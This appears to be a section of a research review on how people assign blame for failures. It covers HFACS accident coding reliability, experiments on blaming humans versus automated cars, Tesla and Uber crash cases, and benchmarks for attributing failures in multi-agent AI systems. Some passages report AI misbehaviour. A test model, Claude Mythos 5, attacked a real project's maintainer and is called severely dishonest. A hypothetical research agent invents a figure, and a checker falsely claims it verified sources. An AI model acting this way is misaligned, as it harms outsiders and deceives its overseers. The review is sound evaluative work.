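Accident investigators often have to sort causes into standard categories, so that an air force or a company can count them and look for trends. One widely studied scheme is the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, or HFACS, which Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell developed. It has four broad levels:

- **Unsafe acts** are errors and violations by the people closest to the accident.
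- **Preconditions** are circumstances such as fatigue, bad weather or poor communication.
- **Unsafe supervision** includes bad planning and failure to correct a known problem.
- **Organizational influences** include budgets, workplace culture and procedures.

The four levels contain 19 categories. In the market study, the analyst's decision to sign might be a *decision error* or, if everyone at the firm signs without checking, a *routine violation*. If the firm allowed only ten minutes to read the draft, that might be *inadequate supervision* or *planned inappropriate operations*. An accident can have causes at every level, so investigators don't have to choose just one.

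In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai (2013) had 125 people trained in HFACS each classify 95 causes from real accident reports. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.79 for the four HFACS levels and 0.67 for the 19 categories. Alpha for individual categories ranged from 0.46 for decision errors to 0.82 for the physical environment, and three of the five least reliable categories concerned supervision. The share of coders who chose the most popular category ranged from 99% on the easiest cause to 22% on the hardest. Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) concluded in the journal version of the study that HFACS is reliable.

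Two weeks later, 59 of the coders classified the same causes again. For the 19 categories, the average alpha between a coder's first and second answers was 0.77. Coders therefore disagreed with themselves at 23% of the rate expected by chance and with one another at 33%, so about 70% of the disagreement between people appeared even when the same person answered twice. Diamond and colleagues could not tell whether jurors differed because of stable traits or randomness. In this much simpler task, most of the disagreement seems to have been random. Some coders may also have remembered their earlier answers, which would have made them seem more consistent than they were.

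Ergai's coders had an easier job than investigators do, because someone had already found the causes and written each one down in a sentence.

### When reviewers have to find the causes

The US Department of Defense uses its own version of HFACS, which adds 147 detailed codes called nanocodes, such as "checklist error" and "overconfidence". In *HFACS with an additional level of granularity*, O'Connor (2008) gave each of 123 naval aviators an account of one of two real accidents and asked them to select the codes that applied. The aviators were training as safety officers, and the exercise counted towards their grades.

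The aviators agreed well about what had not caused the accidents. Of the codes that most of them rejected, 72% in one accident and 88% in the other met O'Connor's standard for substantial agreement. None of the codes that most of them selected met it. The standard was strict, requiring nearly nine in ten aviators to give the same answer about a code. Still, in one of the accidents, more than a fifth of the answers omitted even the most commonly selected cause, a breakdown in visual scanning.

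Reviewers can show good overall agreement because they agree on which causes are irrelevant, even when they disagree on which ones are real. O'Connor, Walliser and Philips (2010), in *Evaluation of a human factors analysis and classification system*, had 22 officers classify the causes of an aviation incident from an interview with someone involved. The average kappa was 0.75, which suggests good agreement, but only 22.5% of the selected codes were chosen by at least half of the officers. That percentage may slightly understate agreement, because if a code counts as selected when a single officer picks it, a larger panel will tend to have more codes with little support.

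Real accident boards work as teams, which might improve agreement. O'Connor and Walker (2011), in *Evaluation of a Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, divided 204 students training as aviation safety officers into 30 groups and gave each group the evidence from one of two accidents. At least half of the groups agreed on only 14.6% of the selected codes. This figure is not strictly comparable with the one from the 2010 study, which used a different incident, but there is no sign that working in teams solved the disagreement. As with Hofer's physicians, groups that had each reached a joint answer often disagreed with one another.

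The developers of HFACS and its critics interpret this evidence differently. Cohen, Wiegmann and Shappell (2015), in *Evaluating the reliability of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, reviewed 14 papers and found that most reported acceptable reliability. Burnham (2017), of the US Air Force Safety Center, replied that only six of the papers had specifically examined reliability, and that five of those six found HFACS unreliable. By then the Air Force had stopped using the military version for its less serious ground accidents. Shappell answered that nanocodes are not part of HFACS, that they make agreement harder, and that the military should have reduced the number of nanocodes instead of abandoning the system.

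Shappell has a point about the nanocodes, as Ergai's results show that people agree better on broad levels than on finer categories. But the original categories have been unreliable outside training courses too. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* tested them on military air traffic control incidents and found low agreement among both air traffic controllers and specialists in human error. Shappell also objects that some studies made people find the causes before classifying them. That does lower agreement, but investigators have to do both, and so does anyone who reviews a failed AI run.

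### How manuals shape the causes people find

Investigators can only classify causes they have looked for. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* examined what eight accident investigation manuals assume about how accidents happen. All eight treated accidents as the result of complex but linear chains of cause and effect, and they generally directed investigators to people, technology, organization and information. The paper argues that the causes investigators find reflect these assumptions, and that organizations then usually treat each cause as a specific problem to fix.

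The evidence that manuals influence investigators' conclusions comes from reading the manuals. The effect is plausible, because an investigator whose manual has no section on staffing has little reason to ask how many people were on duty. But its size is unknown until someone runs an experiment that gives the same accident to teams with different manuals and compares their conclusions.

*A method to identify investigative blind spots (MIBS)* (Lundberg, Woltjer and Josefsson, 2022) describes issues that investigators systematically fail to address, either because their method leaves them out or because they work under pressure. For example, an investigator with a deadline may skip the interviews with senior managers and report only what the crew did.

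Like a manual, the form a panel fills in limits which causes reviewers can report. If the form for the market study asks for one agent and one step, reviewers can't record that the firm gave the analyst too little time. They would all leave out the firm, and their agreement on the remaining options would make the labels look more reliable than a more complete form would. An HFACS form would at least prompt reviewers to consider the firm, though Ergai's coders had particular trouble with supervision.

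### What raises agreement, and whether it raises accuracy

Training and experience seem to help reviewers agree. Cohen and colleagues found higher reliability in studies with more training, and Localio's physicians tended to agree more when they had reviewed more records. But Forster's 30 physicians still differed greatly after all taking the same course.

Narrower questions seem to improve agreement more. *Development and validation of a novel tool for identification and categorization* reports on reviewers who looked for errors of communication, decision-making, situational awareness and leadership in 430 surgical deaths. Kappa for these questions ranged from 0.79 to 0.92, much higher than in the general reviews of medical care. Kappa for all four questions together was 0.69, because each question gave reviewers another chance to disagree. The researchers had refined the tool after an earlier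 trial, and agreement rose on most questions but fell from 0.89 to 0.79 for situational awareness.

Forster and colleagues would prefer explicit criteria to personal judgment, but they think medical care is too complex for anyone to write criteria for most kinds of adverse event. A rule can also increase agreement by changing the question reviewers answer. For example, if a hospital declared every infection after surgery preventable, reviewers would no longer have to judge whether each one could have been prevented.

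Few of these studies checked whether better agreement meant more correct answers. Training could raise agreement by teaching people to recognize real causes or to give the answers their instructor would give. O'Connor did compare the naval aviators' codes with an outside standard, set by two psychologists with experience of accident investigation. The aviators agreed with the psychologists significantly more often than chance on only 6 of the 21 codes the psychologists selected for one accident and 9 of the 26 they selected for the other. They agreed significantly less often than chance on 8 codes for the first accident and 9 for the second.

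The aviators appear to have scored poorly, but the standard they were scored against also has a weakness. The two psychologists chose their codes by consensus, and Hofer's experiment suggests that another pair might have chosen different ones. Accidents with a known cause would give a better standard. For example, instructors could disable an instrument during a simulated flight and see how many investigators identify the failure. This would test whether investigators can identify a cause, but not whether they are right to call someone's supervision inadequate, because that judgment also depends on what a supervisor ought to do.

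## Experiments and real cases in which people and machines share the fault

The experiments and court records covered so far mostly concern people and organizations, but two of the three parties in the market study are programs. If reviewers would blame a human checker more than the checking agent for passing the same draft, their answers depend partly on whether the checker is a person or a program. Most research on this question uses crashes of partly automated cars, in which a person and a machine share the driving.

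### When both drivers make a mistake

Awad, Levine and their co-authors (2020) asked Americans about invented crashes in which a car kills a pedestrian. Each car has a main driver, who steers, and a backup driver, who watches and should step in if the main driver makes a mistake. Either can be a human or a machine. In the most important version, the main driver stays in a lane where someone is walking and the backup driver fails to swerve, so both are at fault. Participants rated how blameworthy each driver was and how much each had caused the death, using 100-point scales. The two ratings were so similar that the researchers combined them.

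The first experiment in the paper had 786 participants. An earlier version of the paper, by Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, gives the average ratings:

| Main driver | Backup driver | Rating of main driver | Rating of backup driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Human | 73.5 | 74.0 |
| Human | Machine | 77.7 | 53.5 |
| Machine | Human | 57.2 | 72.7 |
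| Machine | Machine | 67.5 | 68.5 |

The drivers do the same things in every row. A machine got 11 to 15 points less blame when its partner was a human than when its partner was another machine. Participants had rated humans and machines as equally competent, so lower expectations of the machine don't seem to explain the difference.

The effect became much smaller in later experiments. The human's rating was about 17 points higher than the machine's in this experiment and in a second one, but the gap fell to 11 points when 375 people read about the crash in a realistic newspaper article. The gap was only 2.6 points, with a margin of error of less than two points, when the polling company YouGov used the same kind of article with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. For a panel that divides fault, the size of the gap matters more than its direction, although Awad and Levine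 emphasize that 33 of 40 demographic groups blamed the human more. As shares of 100%, the ratings would give the human 56% or 59% in the table, depending on the role, but only about 51% in the national sample.

Participants also judged crashes in which only the backup driver made a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian whom the main driver would have missed. They blamed machine and human backup drivers about equally, with ratings of 84 and 87 respectively.

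### Why other experiments point the other way

According to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver*, Peng Liu of Tianjin University and his colleagues described hypothetical crashes of partly automated cars to participants, some caused by the automated system and some by the human driver. Participants blamed the system and its manufacturer more for the crashes it caused than they blamed human drivers for theirs. They also wanted more compensation for the system's victims and judged its crashes to be more severe, whether the victim was injured or killed. Liu attributes this to the stronger negative feelings that crashes caused by automation provoke.

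Other experiments had results similar to Liu's. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers in both easy and difficult situations. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues at Cardiff University compared six accidents, each described identically except for whether a human or an autonomous vehicle was driving. People blamed the autonomous vehicle more in five of them. In the sixth, they blamed the human driver much more, and a follow-up experiment linked this to how foreseeable the accident was.

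The earlier studies conflict partly because the researchers compared different things, as *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), a study of how mock jurors divide fault when generative AI is involved, points out. Liu compared two crashes with one culprit each, while Awad and Levine compared two culprits in the same crash. This difference can't be the whole explanation, because Awad and Levine's participants also judged crashes with a single culprit and blamed humans and machines about equally.

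In a later paper from Liu's group, *When both human and machine drivers make mistakes*, Zhai, Gao and colleagues (2023) studied public comments on a 2018 crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, then ran an experiment based on it. People held the test driver more responsible than the manufacturer. When the experiment described an ordinary driver instead, they divided responsibility equally between driver and manufacturer. A test driver's job is to watch the car, so people may have been judging how far the driver fell short of that duty. It made no significant difference whether the driver had chosen to do something distracting or had lost concentration.

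The amount of control a human has also seems to affect how much responsibility people assign them. Zhai, Wang and Liu (2023), in *Human and machine drivers*, surveyed 1,657 people in China and South Korea about crashes in which the human was a supervisor, a backup driver or only a passenger. The more the car drove itself, the less responsibility people gave the human, partly because they thought the human had less control. This was true whether participants rated responsibility or divided it.

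The difference in how people blame humans and machines may disappear when neither party supervises the other. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, ran three studies with 628 participants, using stories about driving, medicine and the military in which a human and a machine acted independently. Participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, and blamed humans and machines equally for it. In the third study, the more participants blamed one party, the less they blamed the other.

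These results don't support a general rule that people are too harsh or too lenient towards machines. In Zhou (2025), a review of 162 studies that compared how people treat artificial agents and other humans in matched situations, people attributed less responsibility to the agents on average. But that average covers many kinds of situation, and a panel that reviews one kind of failure could attribute either more or less responsibility to a machine than to a human.

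*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) includes the experiment closest to an AI agent's failure. A user gives an AI system a harmless goal, and the system causes financial losses by choosing a harmful way to reach it. The 50 participants saw the AI as the greater cause of the losses and as better able to foresee them, with foreseeability ratings of 68 for the AI and 38 for the user. This may be another case of people naming whoever broke a norm as the cause, since the user's instruction was harmless. People would probably judge the research agent in the market study similarly, because nobody told it to invent a growth rate.

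A panel's organizers could measure this bias by showing half the reviewers the market study as it happened and the other half the same messages with the checker described as human. If the checker's average share of the blame differed between the two groups, reviewers would be reacting to the label. That difference might be defensible when reviewers judge fault, since a firm can reasonably expect different things of a person and a program, but it would be hard to defend when they identify which step caused the failure.

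### When a radiologist disagrees with the AI

An AI system can also change how people judge a human without being blamed itself. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein and colleagues (2025) asked 1,334 American adults to act as jurors in a hypothetical lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Depending on the version, the radiologist had worked without AI, used an AI system that also missed the problem, or used one that found it.

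In the brain bleed case, about 73% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had found the bleed, compared with 50% when the AI had missed it. In the cancer case, the figures were about 79% and 64%. When the AI had made the same mistake as the radiologist, participants judged the radiologist about the same as one who had worked without AI.

It's reasonable to blame someone more for ignoring a correct warning, but how much more depends on how often the warnings are wrong. If half of an AI system's alarms are false, a radiologist who dismisses one may have read the scan carefully and made a defensible choice. Telling participants about the system's false alarms made them much less likely to side with the patient in the brain bleed case, but had less effect in the cancer case. Reviewers who see only the alarm that turned out to be right judge much as people do with hindsight.

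The participants decided whether the radiologist was liable and didn't divide fault between the radiologist and the AI's developer, so the study doesn't show what share a jury would give the developer. But it suggests that reviewers of the market study would blame the analyst more if the checking agent had flagged the 14% and the analyst had signed anyway. The reviewers would need to know how many correct figures the agent had also flagged.

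### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who absorbs the blame when a larger system fails, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) describes this concern in driving, defense and healthcare. It suggests that observers blame the nearest operator because the most visible part of the failure is that this person did not step in. In medicine, the term *liability sink* describes the legal version, in which a clinician becomes liable for a mistake that began with an AI tool.

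Elish's examples include aviation, and *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies her idea to the crash of Air France Flight 447, the Chernobyl disaster and the Uber crash. It also describes a nurse who must check a medical chatbot's advice. If the chatbot recommends drugs that are dangerous together and the nurse misses the danger, people blame the nurse.

The argument depends on a descriptive claim, that people assign operators a large share of the blame, and a normative one, that this share is more than operators deserve. Support for the normative claim comes from research on how people supervise machines. Avery (2022) lists complacency, inattention, loss of skill and excessive trust in the machine as reasons people perform badly when a machine suddenly hands them control. A driver who has watched a car steer itself without trouble for an hour may need several seconds to understand what is happening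 but may have only one second to do so.

Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether people take this into account. Each of 250 participants read one of five stories in which a car has driven itself well for a long time, then suddenly asks the driver to take over. The driver fails and the car crashes. In some versions the driver is paying attention, and in others looking for a podcast, reading the news or daydreaming.

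Participants rated the distracted drivers as much less aware of the road and therefore less able to avoid the crash. But a driver's perceived ability to take control had no detectable effect on how much responsibility participants assigned. On a 100-point scale, they gave the car about 65 points less responsibility than the driver, and the manufacturer about 56 points less. They held daydreaming drivers about as responsible as those who had chosen to use the entertainment system.

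This is good evidence that people don't excuse drivers for being slow to take over, but weaker evidence that the blame is undeserved. The researchers deliberately kept the meaning of "responsibility" broad, so someone who gave the driver 80 points may have meant only that watching the road was the driver's job. Since every story involved a partly automated car, the experiment can't show whether the drivers received more blame than they would have in an ordinary car.

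Awad and Levine's experiment included that kind of comparison, and it casts some doubt on the metaphor. Humans who shared the driving with a machine received ratings of 77.7 and 72.7, close to the 73.5 and 74.0 for humans who shared it with another human. The machine's rating fell, but the human's barely changed, so the blame didn't shift to the human. The nearest person also doesn't take all the blame when that person has nothing to do. In a fully automated car that failed to swerve, the machine averaged 76 points and the human inside it 33.

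The rating form can create the shift in blame. When panels rate each driver separately, a human backup driver gets about the same score whether the main driver is a human or a machine. If the same ratings are converted to shares of 100%, the backup driver's share rises from 50% with a human main driver to 56% with a machine, only because the machine's rating is lower. A company that asks reviewers to divide 100 points between an analyst and two agents might conclude that the analyst is taking blame for the agents' mistakes. Separate ratings would show whether reviewers were harsher on the analyst or more lenient towards the agents.

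### A jury divides fault between Tesla and a driver

In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a jury had to divide fault for a real crash of this kind. On April 25, 2019, in Florida, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, turned on when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

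In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami put 33% of the responsibility on Tesla and the rest on McGee. According to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was about $43 million, which implies a total of about $130 million. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, so the company owed about $243 million.

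The jury found McGee about twice as responsible as Tesla. This is some evidence that people don't put all the blame on the human, even one who had taken his eyes off the road. But we can't tell from one verdict what a second jury would have decided. Tesla's 33% share of the responsibility also doesn't capture everything the jury thought of its conduct, because much of the jury's disapproval may have gone into the punitive damages. The jury couldn't punish McGee in the same way because he had settled separately and wasn't a defendant at the trial.

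Tesla's appeal was still pending in July 2026. On July 9, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief asking the federal appeals court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argue that Florida law sets this limit, which would reduce Tesla's bill to about $172 million, and that very large punitive awards discourage useful innovation. Reducing the punitive damages would not change Tesla's 33% share of the fault.

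No later jury appears to have divided fault between a person and an AI system. In 2023, a Tesla using the company's Full Self-Driving system hit and killed Johna Story, 71, who was directing traffic around a crash on an Arizona highway. Her daughter sued both Tesla and the driver, which might have led to such a verdict, but the case settled on undisclosed terms, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Settles Lawsuit Over Deadly Crash Involving Full Self-Driving* (2026). Carscoops' *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (2026) reports that Tesla settled another suit, over a death involving Autopilot, in September 2026. For now, there are very few jury verdicts to compare with a panel's division of fault.

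### One death in Tempe, several findings

The Uber crash happened in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Several bodies examined it, each with a different question in mind.

A county prosecutor decided not to charge Uber with a crime. Another county's prosecutors charged the test driver with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

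The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents to prevent future ones and doesn't decide legal liability, reached a broader conclusion in 2019. It found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also found that Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its test drivers weakly and lacking measures against complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

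In the public comments that Zhai, Gao and colleagues analyzed, people held the driver more responsible than the manufacturer, but still blamed the manufacturer in part.

If the prosecutor, the NTSB and the commenters each had to name a single culprit, they would probably all name the driver and appear to agree perfectly. But they judged Uber differently. The prosecutor found no crime, the NTSB found serious management failures, and many commenters thought the manufacturer shared the responsibility. These judgments are compatible, because a company can contribute to a death without committing a crime. A benchmark that recorded only the most responsible party would omit the finding most useful for preventing another crash, that Uber needed to supervise its drivers better.

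Even descriptions of what the machine did vary. Avery writes that the AI handed control to the driver at the last second. Awad and Levine write that the car recognized a few seconds before the crash that it should brake, but didn't. A reviewer who read only Avery might focus on whether the driver had time to react, while one who read only Awad and Levine might focus on why the car didn't brake.

### When the data changes the story

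On June 19, 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left the road in Katy, Texas, and crashed through the wall of a house, killing a 76-year-old woman. The driver told the sheriff's office that an automated driving system had been engaged (Stan, 2026, *Tesla sued over fatal Texas crash the driver says happened on Autopilot*). Officers found no evidence of a mechanical fault. Within a week, the woman's family sued both Tesla and the driver, repeating his account in their suit.

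The NTSB published preliminary findings in July. The driver had overridden the car's driver-assistance system, according to Shepardson's *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (2026). He had pressed the accelerator all the way down, and the car had reached more than 70 miles an hour, according to data reported in ABC13 Houston's *Tesla driver manually overrode FSD, reached speeds of more than 70 mph* (2026). The Associated Press interpreted the findings as suggesting that the software was not at fault, in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash* (2026).

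A panel that met in June, with only the driver's statement, might reasonably have put most of the blame on the car, but in July it would probably have put most of it on the driver. If its members had all agreed in June, their agreement would have reflected only the evidence they shared.

The driver's statement may still be true despite the data. A driver can override only a system that is on, so the system may well have been engaged until he pressed the pedal. The pedal record also can't show why he pressed it, whether a better design would have prevented the crash, or what each party should have done. In the Miami case, Tesla similarly argued that McGee had overridden Autopilot because his foot was on the accelerator, but the jury still assigned the company a third of the responsibility.

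Reviewers of AI failures face the same problem when an agent describes its own work. In the market study, the checking agent might write that it had compared every figure with its source, even though the trace has no record of it opening one. Reviewers who saw only the agent's final message would probably look for the mistake elsewhere. They should have the full record of its actions before they assign blame.

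### A test with two interested parties

In July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted against a real software project and its maintainer during a security test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models. The institute reported that no harm resulted. Both organizations then published accounts of what had gone wrong. Each had a stake in whether the main problem was the setup, for which the institute was responsible, or the model's behavior, which reflected on Anthropic.

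The institute's account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), describes replays of the scenario. Telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person didn't make it attack less often. When the researchers asked it separately, it often answered that such an attack would be harmful. These results make it less likely that the model simply mistook the target for part of the test, and they put more of the blame on the model.

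Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the test ran with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off. It also calls the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". That criticism deserves some weight because it goes against Anthropic's interest, whereas the institute's replays favored the institute. However, others could repeat the replay experiment, so its value depends less on who ran it.

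Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so the drop in attacks may reflect better recognition of tests rather than better behavior. It is therefore not clear evidence that the problem lay in the older model and that Anthropic has fixed it.

The two accounts can both be right about the causes. The model's conduct caused the attack, and the internet connection, which the institute could have cut, let it reach someone outside the test. Dividing the fault is harder, because it depends on what precautions a tester should take with a model whose safeguards are off, and on how reliably a developer should ensure that such a model leaves outsiders alone. A panel with no ties to either organization would have to settle those standards before its percentages meant much.

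## Human labels of which AI agent caused a failure

Benchmarks for automated attributors mostly get their correct answers from a few experts who read failed runs. The experts usually name one agent and one step instead of dividing fault in percentages. This should make agreement easier, since Votruba's mock jurors agreed more on who was most to blame than on how much blame to assign. But experts can only agree on which agent to blame if they use the same rule for choosing it, and the benchmarks have conflicting rules.

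### The decisive error

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, the first benchmark for automated attributors. It contains 184 failed attempts to answer practical questions, such as when the train that carried the most passengers on a certain day in 2019 was due to arrive in Pompano Beach, Florida. In 126 of these, a program had assembled a team of agents for the question, and the runs lasted at most ten steps. The other 58 came from Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents, and some lasted 130 steps.

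Each label consists of an agent, a step and a written reason. Zhang and colleagues use a thought experiment to define the right step. Let τ stand for a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take a failed run in which agent i made a mistake at step t, and replace that action with a correct one. The steps before t stay the same, and the later ones change accordingly. The mistake is a *decisive error* if the new run succeeds:

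Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ with step t corrected) = 0

Δ(i, t) = 0 otherwise

When a run contains several decisive errors, the label is the earliest one. The market study would have succeeded if the research agent had left a gap at step 4 instead of inventing the 14%, or if the checking agent had flagged the figure at step 9. Both errors are decisive, but the research agent's came first, so the label is the research agent at step 4.

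The definition doesn't specify how much of the later run changes when a mistake is corrected. Zhang and colleagues write that the later actions are "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". Suppose the research agent had also searched the wrong database at step 2. If correcting that search doesn't change the agent's later behavior, it still invents the figure and the run still fails, so step 2 is not decisive. If everything after step 2 also goes right, the run succeeds, and step 2 becomes the label because it is the earliest mistake. Zhang and colleagues probably mean that later mistakes stay in place, since they note that not every mistake leads to failure. But an annotator reading a log has to imagine the new run, and two annotators may imagine it differently.

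The guideline also told annotators that if several agents had made mistakes, they should choose the agent with the most serious one and label that agent's first mistake. They had to pick an agent even when none had made an obvious mistake. In the market study, one annotator might think inventing a figure is worse than failing to catch it. Another might blame the checking agent more, because its only job was to compare figures with their sources. Both would be following the guideline, so some labels in Who&When may mark the worst error rather than the earliest.

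### Three rounds of labeling

In the first round, Zhang and colleagues divided the failures equally among three experts on AI agents, who each worked alone and marked the labels they were unsure of. In the second round, the three experts discussed the uncertain labels until they all agreed, rather than taking a majority vote. In the third round, each expert checked a colleague's labels to make sure they had all applied the same standards, and they discussed and relabeled any failure whose label looked wrong.

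The three experts each spent 23 to 31 hours on this work, which comes to about 27 minutes per failure for the three together. They marked 15% to 30% of their labels as uncertain, then voted on one another's uncertain cases. Their disagreement before discussing these cases averaged about 20%, according to *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

These figures cover only the failures that an expert found difficult. One annotator chose each of the other 70% to 85% of the labels, and the only check came from a colleague who could already see the label. Judges who set bail or sentences tend to follow a recommendation they have seen, and annotators may do the same. The labels may be good, but Zhang and colleagues did not have two experts label the full set independently, so nobody can calculate kappa or alpha to measure how reliable the labels are.

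### Blaming the source or the safeguard

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures. Each label marks the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. An early mistake does not count if a later agent is explicitly assigned to catch it, because the run can still recover. In the paper's own example, which is very close to the market study, one agent makes up a fact, a verifier two steps later fails to detect it, and the label goes to the verifier.

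Under this rule, the culprit in the market study is the checking agent at step 9, whereas under Who&When's earliest-error rule it is the research agent at step 4. An attributor that named the research agent would be right on Who&When and wrong on the other benchmark for the same trace.

The recoverability rule also has a gap. Formally, failure is inevitable only when every possible continuation of the run fails. After step 9, the analyst could still have refused to sign, so the failure was not yet inevitable. The rule assigns blame to the checking agent only because TraceElephant labels parts of AI systems, and the analyst is a person. If the firm replaced the analyst with a signing agent instructed to check the figures, the rule would assign blame to that agent instead.

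Other researchers prefer to blame the source of the error. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, argue that a verifier is only the final check, and that people who look only there will overlook problems earlier in the system. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, likewise had annotators choose the stage where the defect entered, if the evidence showed it.

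Annotators could agree on every event in the trace and still give different labels because they follow different rules. The choice of rule should depend on what the label is for. The firm's developers could fix the market study most easily by changing the checking agent, so the recoverability rule would direct them to the right agent. But under that rule, the research agent could invent figures every day and never receive a label, as long as a checker came after it. A benchmark could avoid the choice by recording both steps.

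### What the annotators could see

TraceElephant is one of the few benchmarks to report how well annotators agreed before discussing their labels. Krippendorff's alpha for these first-round labels was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. Krippendorff advises drawing only tentative conclusions when alpha is between 0.667 and 0.8. The agent labels fall within that range and the step labels just below it. Agreement is normally lower on the step because two annotators can name the same agent but different steps.

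Chen and colleagues write that they distributed the traces evenly among three annotators, but alpha can only be calculated from traces that at least two people labeled. They don't report how many traces had more than one label in that round, so it is unclear how many these figures cover. The annotators later discussed the uncertain cases and reached unanimous answers. Hofer's physicians also agreed much more with each other after discussion, but hardly any more with colleagues who hadn't taken part, so another group of three annotators might settle on different labels.

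TraceElephant's annotators had a clear advantage over Who&When's because they could see what each agent received, while the logs in Who&When contain only what each agent wrote. In the market study, a log without inputs would show that the checking agent approved the draft, but not whether it had the list of sources. Without the list, the agent could not have checked the draft against the sources, and the fault would lie with whichever part of the system should have supplied the list.

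Chen and colleagues estimate that developers cannot reliably attribute at least 21% of the 184 failures in Who&When (about 39) from logs of this kind. They give one example, for which they reran the system to recover the missing inputs, but they don't explain how they counted the others, so the figure is rough. They were also presenting a rival benchmark.

An experiment on their own traces gives this some support. When they removed the inputs and the system descriptions, an automated attributor's step accuracy fell from 30% to 17%. Part of that drop is unsurprising because the labelers had seen the full traces. The result still shows that the missing material affects which step looks responsible.

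### When experts can mark every mistake

Some of the disagreement might come from forcing experts to choose a single step. MP-Bench, a benchmark by Yeonjun In and colleagues, doesn't have this restriction. The researchers hired three experts through the freelance marketplace Upwork, after interviewing them and testing them on sample traces. Each expert spent about 115 hours reviewing the same 289 traces alone. They marked every step as correct or incorrect, and for each incorrect step explained what had gone wrong and what the agent should have done.

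Of the steps that at least one expert marked as incorrect, all three experts marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. The last figure somewhat overstates the disagreement, because a step with one mark counts as much as a step with three. Counting each mark equally is fairer, and gives a chance of about 48% that a given colleague also marked a step that one expert had marked.

The researchers conclude that a failure often has no single correct attribution. But they asked for every incorrect action, including each repeat of the same mistake, rather than the step that caused the failure. Experts can disagree about many of the mistakes in a run and still agree on which one was decisive.

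Differences in strictness alone could produce shares like these, but they can't fully explain the experts' disagreements. Three reviewers could rank the steps identically from worst to best but draw the line in different places. If the strictest marked 100 steps, another marked the worst 44 of those, and the most lenient marked only the worst 16, then all three would have marked 16% of the steps, exactly two 28%, and only one 56%. Those shares are almost exactly the published figures. However, the strictest and most lenient reviewers would differ on 84% of the steps, while the highest rate for any pair of the real experts was about 60%.

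A comparison with TraceElephant gives a rough idea of how much MP-Bench's open instructions matter. TraceElephant's annotators had to choose one step, and their alpha of 0.64 means that two of them would choose the same step about two-thirds of the time. The corresponding figure in MP-Bench is 48%. If the instructions caused the whole difference, they would account for about a third of the disagreement in MP-Bench, but the experts, traces and labeling rules also differed. A better test would have the same experts label the same traces under both sets of instructions.

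The MP-Bench shares also can't be corrected for chance, because they leave out the steps that nobody marked. If each expert had marked half of all steps at random, all three would have marked 14% of the steps with any mark, close to the real 16.2%. If each had marked a tenth of all steps at random, that share would have been only 0.4%. The published shares could therefore mean almost no agreement beyond chance or a fair amount, depending on how many marks the experts made in total. Fleiss' kappa would be about 0.45 if a tenth of all steps had at least one mark and about 0.29 if half of them did, both below the usual standard of 0.6.

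The experts may also have made the same errors, even though they marked the traces independently. According to the instructions, they had the correct answer to each question beside the trace and were to supply one where it was missing. Knowing the answer could have led all three to mark a reasonable step as incorrect, such as a search that happened to find nothing. That would raise their agreement without making their labels more accurate.

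### Labeling the same failures again

Ma and colleagues came across problems with the Who&When labels while trying to find out why language models matched them so rarely. They reviewed 29 of the Magentic-One failures and judged the label uncertain in 14. They give three reasons, and some cases have more than one:

- **Several attempts in one run (9 cases).** The agents fail, make a new plan and try again, and each attempt can have its own decisive error.
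- **Unclear responsibility between agents (5 cases).** One agent gives a bad instruction and another carries it out badly.
- **No clear error at the labeled step (7 cases).** Ma and colleagues could not see what the agent had done wrong there.

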